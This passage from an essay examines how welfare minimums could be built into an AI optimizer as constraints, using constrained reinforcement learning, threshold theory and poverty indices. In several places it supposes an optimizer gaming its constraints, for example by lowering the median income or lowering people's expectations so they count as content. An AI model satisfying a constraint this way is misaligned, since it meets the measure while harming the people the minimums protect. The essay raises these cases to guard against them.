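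Li and Czarnecki warn that the behavior a system learns this way can be "arbitrarily bad", even when some other behavior would reach the threshold. They propose replacing the fixed threshold with a slack, which limits how much worse an action may be than the best available one. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a threshold requires a journey to take at most 30 minutes, while a slack lets it take up to 20% longer than the fastest route. Using a slack may help with learning, but it also changes what people are owed, because a slack doesn't guarantee a minimum. A slack of 10 allows a health of 20 when the best attainable is 30, but rules out a health of 75 when the best attainable is 90, even though 75 is well above the threshold.

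### Putting a price on each minimum

maximize *f*(*x*) + the sum, over all goods, of λᵢ × (*g*ᵢ(*x*) − *t*ᵢ), with every λᵢ at least zero

This formula, called a Lagrangian, replaces each constraint with a term in the option's score. An option loses λᵢ points for every unit below the threshold of good *i* and gains λᵢ points for every unit above it. The number λᵢ is called a multiplier.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows how a penalty can replace a constraint. If *x* must be at least 1, *x*² is smallest at *x* = 1. The constraint can be replaced by adding λ(1 − *x*) to *x*², where λ is the penalty for each unit that *x* falls below 1. When λ = 2, the sum equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, which is also smallest at *x* = 1.

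The right price, which economists call a shadow price, also measures how much tightening the constraint worsens the best achievable result. If the bound in this example falls from 1 to 0.9, the smallest possible *x*² falls from 1 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19, which is close to the 0.2 that a price of 2 predicts. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the prediction holds only for small changes, and that the price is zero for a constraint the best option satisfies with room to spare. A price of 3 on the friendship minimum would mean that raising the minimum by one unit worsens the best achievable *f* by about three units.

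However, weights and constraints give different results on the four outcomes. Suppose *f* is the plain total and the designer puts an extra weight on autonomy, whose minimum is the only one D fails to meet.

| Price of autonomy | A | B | C | D | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 240 | 270 | 315 | D |
| 5 | 50 | 290 | 270 | 290 | B and D |
| 10 | −200 | 340 | 270 | 265 | B |

The hard constraint selects C, but no weight on autonomy makes C rank first. If the weight is below 5, the penalty is too small to rule out D, and if it is above 5, the bonus for surplus autonomy puts B first. Adding weights for health and friendship doesn't help. C ranks first only if the designer also gives extra weight to pleasure, which C already has in abundance.

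Prices are guaranteed to reproduce the constrained optimum only under certain conditions. The survey gives a standard pair: the problem must be convex, roughly meaning that anything between two acceptable options is also acceptable, and some option must satisfy every constraint with room to spare. B meets the second condition, but the list of four separate outcomes fails the first because it has nothing between them. The best score at the best price is 290, and the best total under the hard constraint is 270. The difference of 20 is called the duality gap.

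*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this gap disappears in reinforcement learning with constraints on expected totals, as long as some way of acting exceeds every minimum. For example, if the optimizer brings about D with a probability of two thirds and B with a probability of one third, average autonomy is exactly 50 and the average total is 290. The gap closes because the constraint now applies to an average, but the person still falls below the minimum for autonomy two times out of three.

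Even the best Lagrange multiplier doesn't guarantee an acceptable choice. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that every constrained optimum is among the options that score highest at that multiplier. But an option can score highest without being a constrained optimum. At a multiplier of 5, D alone scores as high as the lottery, so an optimizer that only maximizes the score might settle on D.

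The designer can get C back by charging for shortfalls without paying for surpluses:

maximize *f*(*x*) − λ × the total shortfall

C still scores 270 and D now scores 315 − 5λ, so C comes first whenever λ is above 9. This is the weighted sufficientarianism from the previous section in different notation, because giving units below the threshold a weight of *w* is equivalent to a penalty of *w* − 1 per unit of shortfall. It has the same weakness, since enough extra pleasure would put A first at any fixed λ.

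Letting the penalty weight rise removes that weakness. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) study language models under the constraint that responses must not be harmful. They prove that penalizing only the violations is equivalent to a hard constraint on every response, provided the penalty weight has no upper limit. A real training run stops at a finite weight, so it can only approximate the hard constraint.

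### Averages and guarantees

The formulas so far cover one person and assume that outcomes are certain. With many people, *g*ᵢ(*x*) could mean each person's health or the population's average health. If half the people have a health of 100 and the other half have 0, the average is 50, so the population meets any minimum up to 50. Using an average therefore allows substitution again, this time between people.

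*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes how this can reverse a judgment about two groups. Suppose again that the threshold is 50. In one group, 95 people have 51 and five have nothing, for an average of 48.45. In another, 95 people have 49 and five have 100, for an average of 51.55. A rule that the average must reach 50 passes the second group, where 95% of people don't have enough, and fails the first, where 95% do. Counting the share of people above the threshold corrects this mistake, but even when 95% have enough, the remaining 5% might all belong to the same minority. The paper therefore recommends also checking that roughly equal shares of each group reach the threshold.

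AI developers use averages partly because guarantees are hard to enforce. *Safe RLHF* (2023) presents a method for training a language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. The paper starts with a condition on every response, but replaces it with a limit on expected harm (the average weighted by probability) because safety is hard to guarantee for every response a model might give. During training, the method adjusts the multiplier to balance helpfulness against the limit, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes.

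Peng and colleagues call the resulting problem "safety compensation". Suppose any harm score above zero counts as unsafe, and a model gives two responses that score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes although one response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues also found a model that satisfied the average constraint while nearly half its responses were unsafe.

The standard framework for an optimizer that acts over time is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the situations that can arise, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward. The constrained version adds conditions that the agent's behavior must satisfy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of condition. The table adapts five of them to one person's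 health over twelve months, with made-up limits.

| Form | Condition on health | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | The monthly shortfalls add up to at most 10 on average | A 10% chance of two months at zero |
| Chance of any failure | The chance of at least one month below 50 is at most 5% | Complete loss of health in the unlucky 5% |
| Expected level each month | Average health is at least 50 in every month | A monthly coin toss between 100 and 0 |
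| Certain total | The monthly shortfalls never add up to more than 10 | One month at 40, or ten months at 49 |
| Certain level each month | Health is at least 50 in every month, with certainty | No shortfall |

Another of the seven forms lets the threshold change from step to step. A designer could use it to lower the minimum for health in the weeks after an operation.

The row about the chance of any failure is close to what people usually mean by a reliable minimum, but Wachi and colleagues say such conditions are very hard to solve directly. One workaround is to limit the expected number of bad months instead. The chance of at least one bad month is never greater than that number, so holding it to 0.05 keeps the chance to 5% or less. However, this can rule out good options. A treatment with a 1% chance of twelve bad months, and otherwise none, has an expected number of 0.12, so it fails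 even though its chance of any bad month is well below 5%.

The formulas leave a similar choice, because an optimizer can clip amounts at the minimum before or after averaging them. Suppose the minimum for health is 50, and a person has equal chances of a health of 100 and a health of 0. If the optimizer averages first, it gets 50 and finds no shortfall. If it clips first, the amounts become 50 and 0, which average 25, so the expected shortfall is 25. Vamplew and colleagues recommend averaging first when only the average over many repetitions matters, and applying the formula to each outcome when each one matters separately. For a minimum on health, each outcome matters separately, because a person with a health of 0 gains nothing from the better health she would have had on other occasions.

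The strictest reading of "everyone has enough" requires a minimum level of each good, for each person, at each time. With four goods, a thousand people and twelve months, that makes 48,000 conditions. No health ministry could meet them all with certainty, so limiting the chance of falling short seems more workable. The limit should apply to each person separately, because a limit on the population's average risk could again be met by putting all the risk on a few people.

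A designer also has to ask how likely the trained system is to satisfy its constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of this and develops a method that gives a guarantee with a stated probability. This is the probability that training produces a model that meets the constraint. A designer can be 95% sure that a model meets a limit on average harm even if far more than 5% of its responses are harmful.

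### Sufficient bundles of other shapes

Setting a minimum for each good is only one way to define which lives contain enough. In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) let any set of bundles (combinations of goods) count as sufficient. They rank societies by how many people have a bundle in that set, which generalizes the headcount rule.

This ranking follows from a few conditions. The distinctive one is that if everybody starts with the same bundle and a change to Alice's makes society worse, no change to Bob's can then make it even slightly better. The other conditions are more familiar: the ranking is complete and consistent, it doesn't matter who holds which bundle, and people whose bundles stay the same don't affect a comparison.

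Together these conditions allow only two grades of bundle. Suppose there were three: good, middling and bad. If everyone starts at middling and Alice moves to bad, society is worse. Moving Bob from middling to good would then be an improvement, which the condition about Alice and Bob rules out. Each bundle is therefore either sufficient or not, and only the number of people who have enough is left to compare.

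To get separate minimums, Chambers and Ye assume that more of a good never hurts and add a ban on substitution. If losing some food makes a person's situation count as worse for society, no amount of extra clean water can make up for it. Apart from some technical cases, the sufficient set then contains every combination of goods that meets a fixed minimum for each good. They note that the ban makes sense for food and clean water but less sense for broccoli and cauliflower. How a list divides up welfare goods therefore matters, because splitting one good into two creates a minimum on each half. Someone with many close friends and no relatives could fail a minimum on family ties, even if she has all the companionship she needs.

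A set is a box only if taking the lower amount of each good from any two sufficient bundles always gives another sufficient bundle. With minimums of 50, B and C give 60, 50, 50 and 50, which is sufficient. Under a different rule, a bundle is sufficient if it has at least 40 of each good and a total of at least 240. This set includes B, C and D and excludes A, which is probably closer to most people's judgment than the minimums of 50 are. But the lower amounts from B and D are 60, 60, 60 and 45, which total only 225, so the set isn't a box. It allows some substitution, since a person can have a little less autonomy if she has enough of the other goods, but nothing makes up for having less than 40 of any good.

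Basili and colleagues point out that Chambers and Ye's box allows only one list of minimums, and they let a designer use several. A person has enough if she meets all the minimums on at least one list. One list might require 50 of every good, and another might require 90 of pleasure, health and friendship but only 45 of autonomy. D then counts as sufficient and A still doesn't. Neither list is redundant, because each requires more than the other of some good.

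This is easy to add to a hard constraint, because the optimizer can solve the problem once for each list and keep the solution with the higher *f*. If *f* is the plain total, the first list yields C at 270 and the second yields D at 315, so the optimizer chooses D. But the designer has to decide that 40 extra units of three goods are worth five units of autonomy, and separate minimums were supposed to avoid exchange rates of this kind. That exchange rate applies only to the combinations on the lists, so more pleasure alone can never make A sufficient.

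## How high should each threshold be, and who should set it?

If the health threshold is 50 units, a hard constraint rejects an option that leaves someone with 49 and accepts one that leaves her with 50. One unit of health rarely makes that much difference to anyone's life, so critics object that any exact threshold is arbitrary. A philosopher can defend minimums without specifying numbers, but an optimizer needs exact numbers to apply them.

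### Why 50 and not 49?

Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, describes two ways to answer the objection. One is to admit that the line is somewhat arbitrary and explain why that is acceptable. The other is to find a point where a small change in what a person has makes a large moral difference. That point might be where the obstacles a person faces go from just manageable to just overwhelming.

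Timmer uses both replies. Sometimes, he says, the reason for caring about a good determines the level. If food matters only because people should be well nourished, then enough food is the amount that nourishes them well. In other cases the exact level doesn't matter much. After the tsunami of December 2004, many people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand lacked food, housing and medical care by any reasonable standard. People who disagree about the exact threshold can still agree that these survivors were below it. Since a threshold divides a scale into ranges, Timmer concludes that any good reason to distinguish the ranges is also a good reason to have a threshold.

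That argument supports having a threshold somewhere, but an optimizer needs a specific number. Timmer allows for a border zone where it is unclear whether a person has enough, and suggests three ways to handle it: treat everyone in the zone as having too little, put the burden of proof on whoever thinks they have enough, or leave it to the decision-maker's discretion. Giving an optimizer that discretion would let it choose its own constraint. Treating everyone in the zone as having too little is safer, but it raises the threshold to the top of the zone. If reasonable estimates of how much health is enough range from 45 to 55, the minimum becomes 55, and only outcome B in the first worked example meets it.

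The tsunami example also works because nobody chose where the survivors would end up on the scale, whereas an optimizer does. If it maximizes something else once the minimums are met, it will often bring about lives exactly at the threshold, as in outcome C, so the disputed cases will be common.

How much a threshold's exact level matters depends on its value and its rules of allocation, the other two parts of a threshold in Timmer's analysis. The value may be purely instrumental, as it is for someone who wants minimums only to rule out the electrode case. Any common threshold from 1 to 45 would exclude that case and accept the other three outcomes. But thresholds of 1 would also permit lives with one unit of health, so even this person needs thresholds high enough for an acceptable life.

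The rules of allocation specify how to distribute benefits within each range, whether getting more people across the threshold matters in itself, and which concern takes priority when these conflict. The objection that a threshold's exact level is arbitrary is much weaker against a weighted penalty, where a one-unit difference changes the score by only a few points, than against a hard constraint.

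### What could make a level count as enough?

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether someone has enough. The table applies five of them to nutrition, which has a fairly clear biological requirement, and to friendship, which has none. The entries are rough because most of these tests were designed to assess a whole life rather than a single good.

| A person has enough when | Nutrition | Friendship |
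|---|---|---|
| She is content, for good reasons | Depends on her tastes, and may be well above an adequate diet | Depends on her temperament: one close friend, or a large circle |
| An impartial spectator would feel no compassion for her | Probably a little above hunger | Probably having someone to turn to |
| She can live a minimally good life | A healthy diet she can rely on | Some lasting relationships |
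| The reasons for helping her change | The end of malnutrition | The end of isolation, if that is a separate concern |
| The relevant concerns are fully satisfied | Complete nourishment | Possibly a very high level, or no level at all |

Harry Frankfurt sets the threshold at contentment. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, describes this as a standard of reasonable contentment that doesn't depend on comparisons with other people. A content person may know that more would be better, but she has no active interest in getting it. Robert Huseby adds that she must be content for good reasons, so contentment that results from manipulation doesn't count. An optimizer would need that condition, because lowering people's expectations may be the easiest way to make them content.

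The New Rambler's *Why Equality Matters*, a review of Frankfurt's work, points out that some people settle for less because they think it is all they can get or deserve, while people surrounded by great wealth may refuse to be content with an excellent life. Frankfurt accepts that someone who wants less needs less. This seems wrong for nutrition, since a person used to a poor diet is still malnourished. It is more plausible for friendship, because it is hard to say what besides her own attitude would show that a contented recluse with one friend has too few. The right test may therefore depend on the good.

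Davies raises the further problem that a threshold can mark either the point where people's claims to more weaken or end, or the level below which their claims are urgent. Contentment might mark the first, but plenty of discontented people are in no urgent need. Davies proposes tolerability for the second. A situation is intolerable, in this sense, when a person's burdens crush her, even if she carries on. Signs include pain that makes her give up activities she enjoys, or accepting sluggishness from strong painkillers.

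The positive thesis is about urgent claims, so a hard constraint should probably be set closer to the tolerable level than to contentment. A lower threshold requires fewer sacrifices elsewhere, but it also makes the result depend heavily on what the optimizer does above the minimums, because a life in which every good is just tolerable is not a good life.

Roger Crisp sets the threshold at the point above which a request for help would no longer arouse compassion in an impartial spectator. In his best-known example, Rich and Super Rich could both use a spare bottle of expensive wine, and it doesn't matter which of them gets it. The test is convincing for people that well off, but less helpful in the middle of the scale, where kind people disagree. It also isn't clear that compassion sets the threshold. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, notes that Crisp later said he meant a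 modified compassion that tracks just claims. In that case, Segall argues, the claims determine the threshold, and someone has to say what they are.

Nicole Hassoun asks what a person needs for a minimally good life, and leaves the judgment to someone who is reasonable, free and caring. As Davies reports, she also says you shouldn't call another person's life minimally good if you would not be content with it. This test helps when people have come to expect little because of hardship, since the judge need not have got used to that hardship. But the test evaluates a whole life. To set a minimum for friendship, a designer could describe a life with comfortable amounts of everything else and remove friends until the judge refuses it. The minimum would then depend on the rest of the life, since a judge might accept fewer friends in exchange for excellent health. Whole-life tests therefore allow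 substitution between goods when the thresholds are set, even if the finished rule forbids it.

Liam Shields places the threshold where the reasons for helping someone change. On Timmer's account of his view, this can happen in two ways. A reason may stop applying, as the reason to lift someone out of poverty does once she is no longer poor. Or one reason may weaken until another is stronger. Suppose one reason starts with a weight of 100 and loses a point for every unit the person gains, while another always has a weight of 40. They are equally strong at 60 units, so the threshold is 60.

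Whether anything changes at 60 depends on how the reasons combine. If only the stronger one counts, the case for helping weakens by one point per unit up to 60 and then stays at 40. If the two add up, it weakens at the same rate on both sides of 60 and levels off only at 100, where the first reason runs out. The method can give a precise level only if someone already knows the weights and how to combine them.

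The first of Shields's two routes relies on satiable concerns, an idea from Joseph Raz. A concern is satiable if it can be met so completely that nothing further would meet it better. Hunger is the standard example. Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, calls this kind of view value-satiability sufficientarianism. Basili and colleagues summarize Nielsen's position as being that the threshold should be high enough to satisfy all reasons of justice completely. The negative thesis then becomes almost trivially true, because no one has any claims left. *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* (2017), a reply to Shields, likewise remarks that the negative thesis is more controversial the lower the threshold is. But enforcing a high threshold requires large sacrifices elsewhere, and under a hard constraint it leads quickly to Widerquist's problem of giving up everything else to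 reach the threshold.

Some goods don't seem satiable. A person can always know more, and probably always enjoy more. A designer can still look for a satiable concern connected with the good, such as being able to read a contract or having somebody to call in an emergency. This seems the most promising way to set a hard minimum, because it explains why the minimum is where it is and works for each good separately. But most goods serve several such concerns. A child needs a certain amount of food to survive and more to grow normally, so a designer has to decide which concern sets the minimum.

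### Does the line need a value behind it?

Segall thinks that no test of this kind can succeed, because no underlying value gives any line special importance. He argues against the claim that an outcome is better because people get closer to a threshold or cross it. In an example he takes from Paul Weirich, a spoonful of caviar would give equal utility to a hungry homeless person and a wealthy caviar enthusiast. Sufficientarians would give it to the homeless person. Their reason can't be that he would benefit more, since both would benefit equally.

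Segall then looks for an impersonal value, one that can make an outcome better even if the outcome is better for nobody. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off is one candidate, but it favors the worse-off person at every point on the scale, so it gives no reason for a threshold. Fairness is another, but a sufficientarian would have to explain why the demands of fairness stop or weaken at the threshold, which was the original question. He also considers and rejects virtue, desert and autonomy.

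Part of this argument depends on measuring everything in utility. If welfare is instead a list of separate goods, the caviar relieves one person's hunger and adds to the other's pleasure, and a minimum on nutrition is a reason to give it to the hungry person. Segall says his argument doesn't threaten views about capabilities, though he thinks such views then can't be used to judge how good an outcome is overall. The argument also doesn't apply directly to views about what people owe each other. A hard constraint can be a duty of that kind, which the optimizer must respect whatever it believes about how good the outcomes are.

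Another of Segall's examples is harder to answer. Bob, who is a child or in a coma, can have one of two treatments, and the threshold is 20. The first would certainly leave him at 21. The second has an equal chance of leaving him at 19 or 30, an average of 24.5. Segall's numbers measure utility, but they could as easily measure health, and a minimum that has to hold for certain requires the first treatment. Bob's guardian could reasonably ask why the doctors had given up 3.5 units on average. The threshold justifies their choice only if something important happens to Bob between 21 and 19, such as losing the ability to walk. Anyone proposing thresholds therefore has to answer Segall's challenge separately for each good. Where little changes near the proposed threshold, a gradual penalty is easier to defend than a hard minimum.

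### Voting on the thresholds

People who agree on why there should be a minimum can still disagree about the number. Basili and colleagues say philosophers have written very little about who should choose it. Crisp appeals to his spectator, Hassoun to her caring judge, and Timmer, in later work, to fair democratic procedures. Basili and colleagues develop the democratic idea by asking which voting rules give people no reason to misstate their opinions.

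The simplest case has one good. Suppose three voters think the minimum for health should be 40, 50 and 70. Averaging their answers gives 53.3, but the third voter can raise this to 63.3 by pretending to want 100. Taking the middle value gives 50, and she gains nothing by exaggerating because it stays at 50 whether she says 70 or 100. The middle value is also the majority's choice, since two voters accept 50 as enough and only one accepts 49.

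Basili and colleagues extend this to several goods and to their systems of alternative lists, where meeting any one list is enough. Each voter proposes a system. Under majority rule, a combination of goods is sufficient if it is sufficient under more than half of the proposals. They prove that if the number of voters is odd and preferences are single-peaked, nobody can get a result she likes better by voting dishonestly. If the number is even, a president chosen at random could have a second vote.

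Such a vote can have a surprising result. Suppose Ana proposes minimums of 30 for health and 60 for friendship, Ben proposes 60 and 30, and Cleo proposes 50 and 50.

| Health and friendship | Enough for Ana? | Enough for Ben? | Enough for Cleo? | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 50 and 60 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60 and 50 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 and 30 | No | Yes | No | No |

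Each voter proposed one list, but the majority's system has two: 50 of health with 60 of friendship, or 60 of health with 50 of friendship. Ten units of one good can make up for ten of the other, although none of the three voters asked for this. A designer who wants strict separate minimums could hold a vote on each good instead, which would set both minimums at 50. But only Cleo thinks a person with 50 of each has enough.

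Single-peaked preferences are a demanding assumption. Each voter must have exactly one favorite system, and she must never prefer another system to one that lies between it and her favorite. "Between" has its ordinary meaning when there is a single good, but with several goods, a system lies between two others if it agrees with them about every combination of goods on which those two agree.

A sensible voter can easily fail this condition. Suppose she wants a friendship minimum of 60 but would rather have no minimum than one of 30, which she thinks would lead only to token visits from strangers. The other two voters propose 0 and 30. If she votes honestly, the middle value is 30, her least favorite result. If she votes for 0, the result is 0, which she prefers. Anyone who thinks about how the optimizer would respond to a minimum, or about what would be given up to meet it, may have preferences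 like hers.

Honest votes can also be mistaken. If most voters underestimate how much care a disabled person needs, a majority will set the minimum too low even if nobody tries to manipulate the result. The proof applies to whatever opinions voters hold, so how they form those opinions matters a good deal.

### The UK's Minimum Income Standard

Britain has a public threshold based partly on discussions among ordinary people. The Minimum Income Standard estimates how much money different households need for a standard of living the public considers acceptable. The Centre for Research in Social Policy at Loughborough University calculates it, with funding from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity.

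An early version took two years and combined academic research with a consensus from 39 groups of people, as Professional Adviser's *Living in UK costs 'at least £13,400' a year* reported. A single working-age adult needed £158 a week, a pensioner couple £201, and a couple with two children £370, excluding rent and mortgage payments.

The standard covers more than food and shelter. In *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026*, Blackwell, Stone and colleagues (2026) write that living with dignity and taking part in society also require the resources to maintain relationships, make choices and use essential services. These requirements come close to minimums on friendship and autonomy, but they are minimums on opportunity, because a household at the standard can afford to see friends but may not have any.

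The end result is a single amount of money, which would be a poor constraint for an optimizer. A household with enough income may still have no doctor nearby, and an optimizer that only had to supply the income could leave that unchanged. The public's judgment of what people need, before anyone converts it into pounds, is more useful to a designer.

Discussion has an advantage over the votes that Basili and colleagues describe because it lets people hear each other's reasons and change their minds. A parent might persuade the others that a child needs money for school trips. But a confident speaker can also sway a group, and no theorem guarantees that a consensus will resist this influence. A designer could let people discuss the minimums first, then take the middle value of their private votes.

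### Differences between people and changes over time

A relative threshold depends on how much other people have, while an absolute threshold, such as Timmer's example of the number of calories a person needs to stay alive, does not. Some relative thresholds make bad constraints. If everyone in the lowest percentile of income counts as poor, someone will always be poor, so an optimizer required to leave nobody poor will have no acceptable option.

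Tying the threshold to the median creates a different problem, because an optimizer can meet the threshold by lowering the median. Suppose three people have incomes of 20, 50 and 80, and the threshold is 60% of the median, which is 30. The poorest person is 10 short. An optimizer could give her 10 more, or it could cut the middle person's income to 33. The threshold would then fall to 19.8, and everyone would meet it, though the poorest person would still have only 20.

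Purely absolute levels don't work for every good either. How much political influence a person has depends on how much others have, as Axelsen and Nielsen's example of the aristocrats with two votes showed. A reasonable compromise is to fix the standard and let the resources needed to meet it vary. "Able to take part in working life" can stay the standard for decades, while what a person needs to meet it changes from a bus pass to a bus pass and a phone. The optimizer then can't lower the standard by making other people poorer.

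A fixed standard also accounts for many differences between people, because two people may need different amounts to reach it. In 2025 a single pensioner needed £17,400 a year to reach the Minimum Income Standard if she received Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes. She needed £19,000 if she lived on the full State Pension and did not get the Winter Fuel Payment, according to Loughborough University's *Low-income households still falling short of minimum living standard despite wage rises* (2025).

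Other differences are reasons to doubt the standard itself. Davies points out that many sufficientarians make autonomy, or the ability to form and pursue a life plan, part of having enough. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never have that ability, whatever help they get, yet some of them have good lives, with happiness and loving relationships. An optimizer with a hard constraint requiring the same minimum level of autonomy for everyone would have no acceptable option if even one person could never reach it.

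For people who can't reach the threshold, the usual reply, from Nussbaum among others, is to bring them as close to it as possible. Davies doubts that this always helps. Crossing the threshold was supposed to make the moral difference, so it isn't clear what a person gains by moving toward a threshold she will never cross. The alternative is to keep the autonomy minimum for people who can reach it and add a minimum based on how life feels from the inside, which applies to everyone who has feelings about their life. Someone other than the optimizer would have to decide who is exempt from the autonomy minimum, because declaring a person incapable of autonomy is usually easier than helping her achieve it.

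Minimums based on feelings bring back the problem of expensive tastes. Someone may claim to find life intolerable unless the heating is at 30°C or they can fly abroad for several holidays a year. Davies replies that the money needed to satisfy this person could make life tolerable for several others, that the claim is weaker if the person could change their preferences fairly easily, and that officials can demand better evidence from people who seem to have everything they need. These replies work for a government that weighs claims against each other, but a hard constraint doesn't allow such weighing, so its designer would have to decide in advance which complaints count.

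Lowered expectations do less damage when contentment or tolerability is only one minimum among several. A woman who has learned to tolerate untreated pain may meet the minimum for how her life feels, but she still falls below the minimum for health. Davies admits to having no good answer when only one of the two kinds of minimum can be met.

Thresholds also need revision, partly because the cheaper ways of meeting a need can become less reliable. The Minimum Income Standard gained £200 a year for health services in 2024 because of long waiting lists in the National Health Service. Loughborough University's *Difficulty accessing socially rented homes means some families need close to £8,000* describes a later change, which allowed for families who can't get social housing and have to pay much higher private rents. This change raised the amount some of them need by nearly £8,000 a year. Both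 changes kept the same idea of a decent life, which already included a home and medical care.

An optimizer could make updates of this kind itself, using data on rents and waiting times, as long as someone checks the figures. But it should not decide whether the standard itself changes, such as whether a decent life now includes internet access or no longer includes a separate bedroom for each teenager. Those decisions should go back to the people the minimums protect, because an optimizer limited by the minimums would do better on its other goals if the standard fell.

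## How can one tell that a threshold has been met?

An optimizer can check a welfare good only through a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the good, such as body mass index for nutrition or a survey answer for friendship. Economists who study poverty have a lot of practice with this, because they set minimums on several proxies at once and check which households meet them.

### Two cutoffs

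The most developed method, set out by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement* (2011), uses two kinds of cutoff. Each indicator has its own cutoff, and a person who falls below it is deprived in that indicator. The second kind is the number of deprivations at which a person counts as poor. If the indicators are weighted unequally, this cutoff is a share of the total weight instead.

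The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), applies this method to ten indicators. They cover health, education and standard of living, each with a third of the total weight. A household is poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least one third. The table shows the calculation for a made-up household of five from UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025).

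| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight | This household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Any member under 70 with available data is undernourished | 1/6 | Deprived |
| Child mortality | A child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 | |
| Years of schooling | No member who is old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 | |
| School attendance | A child is out of school before the age for completing class 8 | 1/6 | |
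| Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 | Deprived |
| Sanitation | It has no adequate toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 | Deprived |
| Drinking water | It has no safe source, or the round trip takes 30 minutes or more | 1/18 | Deprived |
| Electricity | It has none | 1/18 | Deprived |
| Housing | The floor, walls or roof are of inadequate materials | 1/18 | |
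| Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one item from a list that includes a phone, a bicycle and a refrigerator | 1/18 | |

The weights add up to 38.9%, so all five people count as poor. If the household gets electricity, its score falls to exactly one third, and it still counts as poor. If it then gets safe water, its score falls to 27.8% and it no longer counts as poor, although someone in it is still undernourished. Another household in UNDP's example has lost a child and cooks with solid fuel. It scores 22.2%, which UNDP classes as vulnerable to poverty but not poor.

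UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 6.3 billion people in 108 countries and classifies 1.2 billion of them (18.9%) as poor. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million, the first increase since the index began in 2010. Updated population estimates for countries without a new survey account for 15.8 million of this increase. The rest reflects a mix of changes in poverty rates, demographic shifts and differences in which indicators the surveys covered. Even with a well-established index, it is hard to tell how much of a change in the count reflects a change in people's lives.

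### One failure or several

If a person must have enough of every good, a single deprivation is enough to fail the requirement. Poverty researchers call this the union approach. *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty* (Alkire and Robles, 2016) compared it with less strict rules, using data on 5.2 billion people in 101 countries.

| A person is poor if she is deprived in | Number of people | Share |
|---|---|---|
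| At least one indicator | 3.9 billion | 75% |
| At least 20% of the weighted indicators | 2.3 billion | 44% |
| At least a third | 1.6 billion | 30% |
| At least half | 818 million | 16% |
| Every indicator | 16 million | 0.3% |

Under the union approach, at least 90% of the population is poor in 46 of the 101 countries. Alkire and Robles doubt anyone would find such figures credible. A high count doesn't by itself refute a demanding standard, since three quarters of these people may really lack enough of something. Their stronger objection is that many of the recorded deprivations aren't real. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, 63% of the population is deprived only in cooking fuel, but many of these homes have chimneys, and the survey didn't ask about ventilation. A parent may misremember a child's age, which can make a healthy child look stunted, and an actor may be underweight because he is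 preparing for a role.

Alkire and Foster would accept the union approach for human rights if everyone would avoid these deprivations when they could, and if researchers could measure each right with "negligible error". In a 2007 working paper on the same method, they had already granted that the approach would make sense if having enough in every dimension were truly essential, as defenders of separate minimums think it is. But their purpose was different, and *Understandings and misunderstandings of multidimensional poverty measurement* (2011) describes poverty as being deprived in several ways at once. A government with a limited budget needs to find the people with the most deprivations, whereas a constraint on an optimizer is supposed to protect every minimum.

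The 2008 version of Bhutan's official Gross National Happiness index counted people as happy only if they had enough on all 72 indicators. *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index*, by Ura, Alkire and colleagues, reports that none of the 950 people surveyed qualified. The 2010 version has 33 indicators and requires enough on 66% of them by weight. By that standard, 48.1% of people were happy in 2022, according to OPHI's *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023). One of them was Karma Lhadon, a 70-year-old farmer and widow who is poor and can't read, but is healthy and belongs to a lively community. She has enough on 71% of the indicators. She would not count as happy if the index set separate minimums for income and knowledge, unless she once had a real opportunity to learn to read and earn more.

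An optimizer could use a cutoff like Bhutan's, but this would allow substitution again. Suppose the four goods in the first worked example have equal weight, and an outcome is unacceptable if the person is deprived in at least a third of them. In outcome D, the person is 5 units short on autonomy and so deprived in a quarter of the goods, which makes the outcome acceptable. In outcome A, the person has nothing but pleasure and is deprived in three quarters, so the outcome stays unacceptable. Most people would probably welcome both results. But the cutoff would also accept a life with 90 units of three goods and no autonomy, because that person is deprived in only a quarter.

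Counting also ignores how deprivations interact, as Permanyer and Riffe point out in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*. Dirty water, for example, may do more harm to someone who is already malnourished. A designer can protect the most important goods by giving each a weight at least as large as the second cutoff, so that failing one is enough to fail overall. If every good gets that much weight, the rule becomes the union approach again.

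### How errors add up

Suppose a person has enough of ten goods, and the test for each good has a 95% chance of correctly passing her. If the errors are independent, her chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About four in ten people who have enough of everything would therefore fail at least one test. With 72 tests, as in Bhutan's first index, only 2.5% of people would pass them all, even in a country where everyone had enough.

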